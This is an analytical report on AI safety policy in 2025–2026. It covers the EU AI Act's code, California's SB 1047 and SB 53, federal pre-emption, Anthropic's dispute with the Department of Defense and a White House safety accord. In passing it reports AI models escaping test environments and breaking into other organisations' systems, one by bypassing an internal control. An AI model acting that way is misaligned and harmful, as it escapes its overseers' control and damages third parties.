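So signing did not protect the two companies from scrutiny after something went wrong. This doesn't show that signing is worthless, because the Commission would have had good reason to question any company whose models had broken into other people's computers.

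Meta, which stayed out of the code, should be a useful comparison. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) mentions hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If the AI Office asked Meta more searching questions about a similar incident, that would suggest that staying out of the code puts a company at a disadvantage. But no public record shows whether the office asked Meta anything, and Meta did not immediately respond to Euractiv's enquiry.

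As of early December 2026, there is also no public sign that the Commission has fined anyone or opened a formal investigation under the rules for general-purpose models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the AI Office as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but requests for information are a preliminary step. The Commission did open a formal investigation into the social network X in January 2026, after sexually explicit images made with Grok, xAI's model, appeared there. It acted under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), so the case is not evidence of how the Commission treats signatories of the code.

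The written promise of different treatment is clear, then, but nobody outside the Commission can yet tell whether it keeps that promise.

### Can the Commission coerce, and can companies prove anything?

In González's model, voluntary disclosure spreads through an industry if the regulator can eventually coerce firms and if firms can prove their type.

The Commission comes much closer to meeting the first condition than the US testing centre does. A company that gives incomplete answers or refuses to let the AI Office evaluate its model can be fined as much as one that breaks the Act's main rules.

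It is less clear how much of this power the Commission can use. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pour Demain, a policy group, has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose AI by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. If it doesn't, the Commission would have less leverage over some of the most alarming model behavior of 2026.

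Coercion also works differently here than in the model, where silent firms pay a higher tax. Companies that stay outside the European code have to do more paperwork instead. A point-by-point comparison with the code might be a burden for a small company, but Meta could easily produce one. And since the Act requires every company to explain itself, a company that doesn't sign isn't silent in González's sense. The Commission can learn about that company's safety work without persuading it to sign.

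The second condition is further from being met. A signature proves only that a company has signed, and although the safety frameworks and model reports that follow contain more information, the companies write them. In November, Pour Demain and other groups argued in an open letter to European leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the Union to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests.

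Those facts would be useful to verify, and the AI Office already has the power to test models itself. But no test can prove that a company will hold back its next model if the risks are too high. An AI company could fill all four risk roles in the code and still release a model that is too risky, much as chemical companies passed their Responsible Care audits without noticeably cutting emissions.

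## California's AI safety laws and the voluntary frameworks before them

Several leading AI companies had already published voluntary safety frameworks when California made such documents compulsory in 2025. In Europe the order was reversed, with the AI Act coming first and the code then describing a way to comply with it. California is therefore a good case for studying whether voluntary commitments forestall a law or help bring one about.

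### When acting early is cheaper than a law

Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli set out the basic argument in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?* (1998). A firm will act voluntarily if doing so removes the threat of a law and costs less than the firm expects to lose from that threat.

Suppose a law would cost an industry 100 and has a 40% chance of passing. The industry expects to lose 40, so it should be willing to spend up to 40 on a voluntary agreement that prevents the law. If firms can do the work at half the cost by choosing their own methods, that 40 buys 80% of the protection the law would have brought. A government that refuses the agreement gets a 40% chance of full protection. Any agreement that provides between 40% and 80% of the law's protection therefore suits both sides, and the outcome depends on who bargains better. Firms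 will commit to less when the law is less likely to pass. If its chance falls to 10%, the range drops to between 10% and 20%.

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) considers the people who would have to campaign for a law. If the law is worth 30 to them and a successful campaign costs 20, they would gain a net 10 by campaigning. If the industry voluntarily provides slightly more than 10 of the 30, the remaining benefit is less than the cost of a campaign, so they have no reason to campaign. The public is no worse off than it would have been after a campaign, and the industry provides only about a third of what the law would have required. If a campaign cost only 5, the industry would have to provide more than 25 to prevent one.

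This all assumes that firms do what they promise. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* accepts that self-regulation can benefit society by saving the costs of making a law, but only if firms make a genuine effort. Activists may also keep campaigning. In Egorov and Harstad's model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, firms regulate themselves to forestall a public rule, while activists prolong boycotts to make one more likely.

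Experiments suggest that companies can weaken demand for regulation by adopting voluntary programmes. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes and then measured how much regulation they wanted. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on stricter rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. The participants were judging environmental problems, and people who want a law less won't necessarily vote against it. Still, the participation condition matters for AI, where it is easy to find companies that stay out of a pledge or sign it and do nothing.

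### SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to adopt a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules and caused serious harm.

Wiener argued that the bill would require large AI companies to do only the safety testing they had already promised. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models.

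In July 2024 Anthropic drew on its experience with its own framework to ask legislators to let companies write their own safety plans. Instead of enforcing standards beforehand, the state would hold companies liable if a catastrophe showed that their plans were inadequate. After legislators accepted some of its proposals, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It pointed out that several leading developers already had similar plans, that others had none, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan.

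Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and might give the public a false sense of security. He did not argue that voluntary commitments had made a law unnecessary, so the veto is poor evidence that the commitments held off regulation, although they may have made it easier for him to wait.

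### SB 53: the frameworks become compulsory

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first American law on the safety of frontier AI and SB 1047 a stricter version of it.

In its findings for the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the legislature noted that the major developers had already made voluntary frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers were reporting consistently or well enough to protect the public. The frameworks thus showed that the practice was feasible, and the gaps in reporting became the reason to require it. This fits the experiments, in which a programme that some companies ignored did little to reduce the demand for rules.

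The 2024 Seoul commitments contain the closest voluntary equivalent, but the law left out parts of them and added provisions of its own.

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Companies that signed | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| The framework | Publish one by February 2025 | Write, publish, implement and comply with one, and review it every year |
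| Danger thresholds | The company sets them | The company sets them |
| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Review the risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy; no explicit duty to stop |
| Reports on new models | Report publicly, with no date given | Publish before or at the moment of release |
| Changes to the framework | Publish the change and the reasons | Publish both within 30 days of a material change |
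| Withheld information | Allowed if publishing would increase risk or expose sensitive commercial details | Allowed for similar reasons, but the company must describe what it removed and keep the original for five years |
| False statements | No specific rule | Prohibited, unless made reasonably and in good faith |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53's rule on reports would have settled much of the argument over Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company might still use that exception to call a release experimental, but hardly for one that was open to every free user.

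SB 53 also gives the state information that no pledge had secured. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) bars developers from retaliating against covered staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. These protections should make it more likely that someone catches a false pledge, since staff can see things that an outsider scoring public documents can't.

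The most demanding promise in the Seoul text, not to build a model whose risks are too high, did not become law. A company that writes such a promise into its California framework has to keep it, but can remove it by publishing a new version with a justification. The law may encourage companies to make vague promises, because breaking a precise one can now lead to a penalty. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though by its own account the law was not the reason. Companies can also keep a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic does, which leaves their most ambitious promises out of the document the state enforces.

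The penalty is also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under the European Act, although fines for several violations could add up.

### The first complaint, and New York's law

In February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had released a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its hacking ability as high. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI said it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

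OpenAI was now accused of breaking the law by not following a sentence it had written itself. Before 2026, the dispute would have been only about whether it had kept its word. But only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, so a watchdog that finds a breach still has to persuade the attorney general to act.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

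### Promises and consumer law

A published promise can have legal force even without a law on AI. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that mislead consumers about something likely to affect their choices. It has often treated a broken privacy policy as deception. In 2011 it accused Facebook of sharing information after telling users they could keep it private, a promise no law had required Facebook to make. Facebook accepted an order to stop, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken that order.

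California's courts have applied the same idea to statements about corporate responsibility. In *Kasky v. Nike*, an activist alleged that Nike had misled the public about conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. The state's supreme court ruled in 2002 that Nike's statements could count as commercial speech, which consumer law can regulate, even though some appeared in press releases and letters. The parties settled in 2003.

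An AI company that advertises its safety testing to customers and then skips it could face a similar claim, but the case would be hard to win. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be false, and a company that sincerely makes a promise and later changes its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. Since 2004, private plaintiffs in California have also had to show that they lost money or property, and few people could show that a skipped test for biological weapons caused them such a loss. SB 53 avoids part of this problem because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies whether or not a customer relied on them.

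### Why a company might want a law

A company may welcome a law because it would cost its rivals more, as Arco did with California's petrol rules. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) offer a less hostile reason in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*: a law can hold companies to a bargain they would like to make but can't trust each other to keep.

Their model has two players. One company makes a general-purpose AI model and raises its safety to some level. Another adapts the model for a particular use, such as medicine, and can raise the safety further. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue. Each bears the cost of its own safety work, which rises with the square of the improvement it makes. If the final product's safety is s₁, the maker's contribution is s₀ and they split the revenue equally, their payoffs in the simplest case are:

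maker: s₁/2 − s₀²

adapter: s₁/2 − (s₁ − s₀)²

Solving the model for three kinds of rule gives these results:

| Minimum safety required by law | Maker's contribution | Final safety | Maker's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4, for the adapter only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the maker and 1 for the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

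The weak rule lowers safety because the maker, knowing that the adapter must reach 0.4 anyway, stops spending on safety, and the adapter does just enough to comply. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for the adapter alone has this effect however the companies split the revenue, unless one of them takes all of it.

Regulating both companies doubles safety and leaves each better off. They could not reach this outcome by agreement. If the maker invested enough to bring safety to 0.5, the adapter would do best to stop at 0.75, which would give the adapter a payoff of 0.31 and the maker only 0.13. The maker foresees this, so it does not invest. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some firms openly ask for regulation.

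The two companies in the model are business partners, so it doesn't directly describe Anthropic and OpenAI. But rivals can have the same difficulty, as in Han and colleagues' model of a race. Anthropic's complaint that it could not pause alone is an argument for a law that would make everyone pause, which SB 53 would not do. SB 53 places its main duties on model makers, so it avoids the mistake in the second row, but it sets no minimum level of safety.

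### The fight over federal pre-emption

Once several states have their own rules, companies have another reason to want a federal law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress is most likely to regulate when supporters of regulation can strike a deal with an industry that fears multiplying state rules more than any single federal one. The deal usually includes federal pre-emption, meaning that the federal law overrides state laws. A state law can therefore be the credible threat in Segerson and Miceli's argument, which companies escape by accepting a federal law.

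Some politicians have tried to remove the threat of state regulation without offering anything in its place. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz sought a moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it (Alvarez, 2025). The Trump administration has since issued an executive order directing agencies to challenge state rules and put pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

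In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years in exchange for new duties on the leading companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but harmful overall because of its sweeping pre-emption. The two representatives introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

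### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that transparency laws were not enough and that the release of models failing high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company also asked Congress not to override state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

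On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe its main provisions.

1. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check companies and their models. The companies could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result.
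2. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.
3. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
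4. The law would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still protect children and civil rights.

Critics thought this draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock, who had criticised the June draft, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, so once the law had overridden the states, only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim thought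 some parts improved on the FRONTIER Act, including the provisions on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not limit regulation. He said Anthropic would revise the section on pre-emption to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended the court's role as protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be too high for anyone to use the power.

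Cimino also said that the risk threshold came directly from California law. The numbers do, but SB 53 uses them to define a "foreseeable and material" risk that a company must assess and disclose. Anthropic's draft would allow a model to be blocked only if a risk of that size were also imminent. A threshold can be far too high for stopping a release even if it is reasonable for requiring a report.

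The wish for a judge is easier to understand, because two days after Amodei called for a power to block dangerous models, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models without publishing its reasons. It is unclear whether the bill would have prevented another such action. Stanciuc reports that the bill barred every other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino said that it left export controls and other national security powers in place. Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to take down a dangerous model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible.

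The draft is probably better evidence of what Anthropic would accept than the company's public statements, because Anthropic wrote it for people who could turn it into law. It is weaker evidence of what the company wants, since a bill meant to win over reluctant legislators will contain compromises. Hashim objects that the compromise was out of date because by October, after a summer of incidents involving AI models, stronger state laws were close and a weak federal law would have prevented them.

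The threat of regulation has grown since then. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and that their leaders support an AI law, although President Trump may resist one. On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation and warned against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. If Segerson and Miceli are right, companies should now be willing to offer more than a year earlier, and legislators have less reason to settle for the October draft.

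## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Anthropic had been sharing models with US government testers since August 2024, and it also supplied the military. In early 2026 the Department of Defense nevertheless declared the company a risk to national security. The dispute is therefore a hard test of the idea that cooperating with one part of a government earns goodwill in the rest. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, and most of the court documents use that name.)

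### The contract and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the federal court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of Defense vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

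Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. They let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and in offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and couldn't alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

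In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

1. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it supply Claude without the limits.
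2. On 26 February Amodei refused in public, saying that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".
3. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.
4. On 4 March Anthropic received the formal designation. The same day the official leading the negotiations, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.
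5. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

Anthropic was the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Croxton notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) that the government more typically gives the label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments.

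### Each side's case

The department argued that elected leaders and the law decide how the military fights, so a supplier should not add limits of its own. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. For example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. That delay could be dangerous during an operation.

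The department also said it could no longer trust Anthropic. It argued that a company that objected to some military uses might secretly train its next model to resist them, and that testers might miss the change because AI models are hard to inspect.

Anthropic said it was not trying to direct military operations. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. If the department disagreed, it could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

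The department's argument about vetoes is a reasonable case for choosing another supplier, and nobody disputed the department's right to do so. But it doesn't explain why a company that sells to the military should have to stop buying Claude for its own accounting.

The argument about sabotage is weaker. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the department later dropped this claim and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other opaque AI models. Its only remaining argument was that it distrusted the company, which it justified partly by citing Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

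### Two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two places because the government had used two different supply-chain laws. The two courts reached opposite conclusions.

| Measure | What it did | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Unlawful (San Francisco, 27 August) |
| Hegseth's directive | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Unlawful (San Francisco, 27 August) |
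| Designation under a 2010 procurement provision | Excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems | Unlawful (San Francisco, 27 August) |
| Exclusion under a 2018 supply-chain security law | Removed Claude from the department's supply chain | Lawful, by 2–1 (Washington, 25 September) |

Lin had already suspended the first three measures in March. In August she ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

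The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was more deferential to the department. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, because it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its September opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

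Both outcomes can stand because the courts reviewed different measures under different laws. But the judges disagreed about the cause of the dispute. The Washington majority thought the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not from its speech (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Lin thought the department would not have imposed such measures over the contract alone, since it had worked happily with Anthropic under the same limits for two years.

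The department said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that day that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's words showed that it had other threats in mind. The department can keep Claude out of its supply chain unless the full court intervenes. Lin's ruling stops other agencies from enforcing Trump's ban.

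### What each side could grant or withhold

Ending the contract would have given the department only modest leverage. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, whereas Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Most of that loss would have come from other customers. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival's model for civilian work for the Food and Drug Administration.

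The government's lawyers later told the court in San Francisco that the designation was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, and even as an ordinary tool for writing the department's software. But after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Cautious contractors may avoid a company the government dislikes even when the law allows them to buy from it.

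The department also escalated unusually fast. A responsive regulator would try warnings and smaller penalties first, but Hegseth went from an ultimatum to a designation in three days. According to the legal blog Notice & Comment, the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

Anthropic had leverage because the government wanted its models. Trump's directive let the department keep using Claude for six more months, which would be odd if Claude were an immediate danger. In April, Anthropic's new model Mythos gave the government more reason to deal with the company. Amodei discussed working together on it with senior White House officials, and news reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it.

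Lin saw a contradiction in Hegseth's two threats, because using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation meant treating it as a danger. The threats are easier to reconcile as bargaining tactics, since either might have ended the restrictions, and a government can badly need a product while distrusting the company that makes it. But if Hegseth chose the designation mainly to win a negotiation, that supports Lin's view that he did not expect sabotage.

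### Did cooperation count?

Anthropic's cooperation on testing did not protect it. Even at the Commerce Department, whose testing centre had the agreement with Anthropic, various offices removed the company's products in early March. Anthropic signed the White House's safety accord in September but remained excluded from military work.

There is too little evidence to conclude that Anthropic's cooperation made no difference, because no company that had never cooperated has refused the same terms, which leaves nothing to compare Anthropic's case with. The department had also rewarded Anthropic's openness before, when it granted the company a clearance that required 18 months of vetting.

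Anthropic's cooperation may have mattered to some agencies and not to others, because they want different things. The testing centre wants to see models early, while the military wants to use them without asking permission. The NSA wants software that finds security flaws. Although it is part of the Department of Defense, it reportedly adopted Anthropic's Mythos model a few weeks after Hegseth had called the company a security risk.

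This explanation is right about how governments work, but the case does not show that any agency was rewarding Anthropic for cooperating. What Mythos could do easily explains the NSA's interest, whether or not Anthropic had cooperated. Goodwill at a small testing centre also does little for a firm if the president can overrule every agency at once. The agencies stopped acting separately once Trump issued his directive. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models the same day, and the State Department, the Treasury and others soon cut ties too.

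The simplest explanation is that the dispute was about terms of use and had little to do with safety programmes. OpenAI had signed a testing agreement in the same month as Anthropic, yet it announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth cut Anthropic off. Since both companies had agreed to testing, their differing willingness to accept the department's terms is a better explanation for why it treated them so differently. According to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026), the Pentagon's lawyers said much the same in March, arguing that the designation came from Anthropic's attempt to limit the military's use of its models rather than from its open disagreement.

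That explains how the dispute began better than why the response was so harsh. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", which are complaints about attitude. In an internal memo, Amodei gave Anthropic's support for AI regulation as one reason the department disliked the company. If he was right, taking a public position on safety did Anthropic some harm, although he was not a neutral judge.

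The refusal was also partly a safety decision. Anthropic had concluded from training and testing Claude that the model was not fit for autonomous weapons, and it refused even though this might cost it a great deal of money. Governments have asked AI companies for this kind of restraint since 2023. The case is little evidence of whether joining a testing programme benefits a company, but it shows that a company can be punished for acting on its own safety judgement when an important customer disagrees.

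### How rivals responded, and what they could learn

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI's deal suggests he was right that the department had alternatives. OpenAI and the department said they had agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in the same internal memo.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, so some of them were opposing a measure that stood to benefit their employer. TechNet (2026) and other trade associations also filed in support. Associations of government contractors told the court in San Francisco that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process.

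Punishing a company that keeps its limits can reverse the condition for sorting. Suppose that publishing a limit on military use wins a company $50 million of business from cautious customers, and that there is a 5% chance the government will later demand its removal. If the demand came, a company that kept the limit would lose $2 billion. Its expected loss is $100 million, more than the business it would gain, so it would not publish. A company that gave way might lose only $200 million through embarrassment, an expected loss of $10 million, so it would publish. Customers would then find limits mainly at the companies least likely to keep them.

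A company's limit is much better evidence of its intentions once someone has tested it. Anthropic knew what Hegseth was threatening when it refused, and a company that had adopted the two limits for publicity would probably have dropped them. But the refusal is evidence only about those two limits. Anthropic dropped another commitment, its promise to pause training, on the day Amodei met Hegseth.

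Refusing quietly might not protect a company. If Lin is right, Anthropic's public statements turned a contract dispute into a punishment, and other companies might conclude that they should keep their refusals private. But the government's lawyers said the department would have judged the risk to be the same without those statements, and the Washington majority blamed the refusal itself. Customers and other governments also learn nothing from a limit they never hear about.

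Settling the limits earlier would not have helped either, because Anthropic's were in place from the start and the department accepted them for two years before it changed its standard terms. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic now argues the September ruling leaves any American company open to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand. A company that sells to the government should therefore work out in advance what it would lose by refusing, including business from the government's other suppliers, and publish only the limits it would keep despite those losses.

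## The 2026 White House accord

Seven months after the Trump administration declared Anthropic a security risk, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to lunch at the White House and signed a safety accord with the president. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI.

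In the summer before the lunch, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models they were testing had got out of their test environments, and in four cases Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems. According to Basu, the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to these failures.

### Four layers of control

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes what companies that train and release frontier models should have in place under the accord.

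1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities, and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
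4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Banks and other large companies use a similar structure to catch fraud and accounting errors. It is a sensible way to get bad news to the top of a company. But all the reports end up with the company's own board, and none of the four layers gives the government access to a model or sets a level of risk at which a company must stop.

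The accord also contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies understood they had to police themselves, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A moral obligation can still constrain a company if breaking it would be embarrassing enough. But the threat of stricter government action was weak that day, because Trump had promised a few hours earlier that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails". The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

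Signing required little new work. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that several of the practices were already in place at all six companies. These practices had not always been enough, since the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. The external auditor and the board committee were probably the most demanding parts of the accord for companies that had neither.

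Signing was also a poor guide to how careful a company was. Anthropic and xAI both signed, though Anthropic had the highest score of the nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index and xAI had one of the lowest.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. It is unclear why.

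Lack of time is a plausible explanation, since the draft went round only shortly before the lunch. General opposition to safety promises is unlikely, because both companies had signed the 2023 White House pledge, the Seoul commitments and the whole European code, and Microsoft had agreed in May to let the US government test its models before release. Bezos stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in 2021, so he may not have been the right person to commit the company. Either company may also have worried about legal risk, because regulators and courts can hold a company to a promise it publishes.

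An official who took a missing signature as unwillingness would have to conclude that Microsoft was less willing than xAI, which seems wrong on almost any other evidence. A government can learn more from a refusal when the company had plenty of time to consider the terms and gave its reasons, as Meta did with the European code.

### Where the draft came from

Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, had proposed the terms of the pledge, whereas a company normally signs terms that somebody else has proposed. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to the state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the lunch, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and discussed it with him. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang, who helped to gather support, and sent a draft to other executives.

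Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

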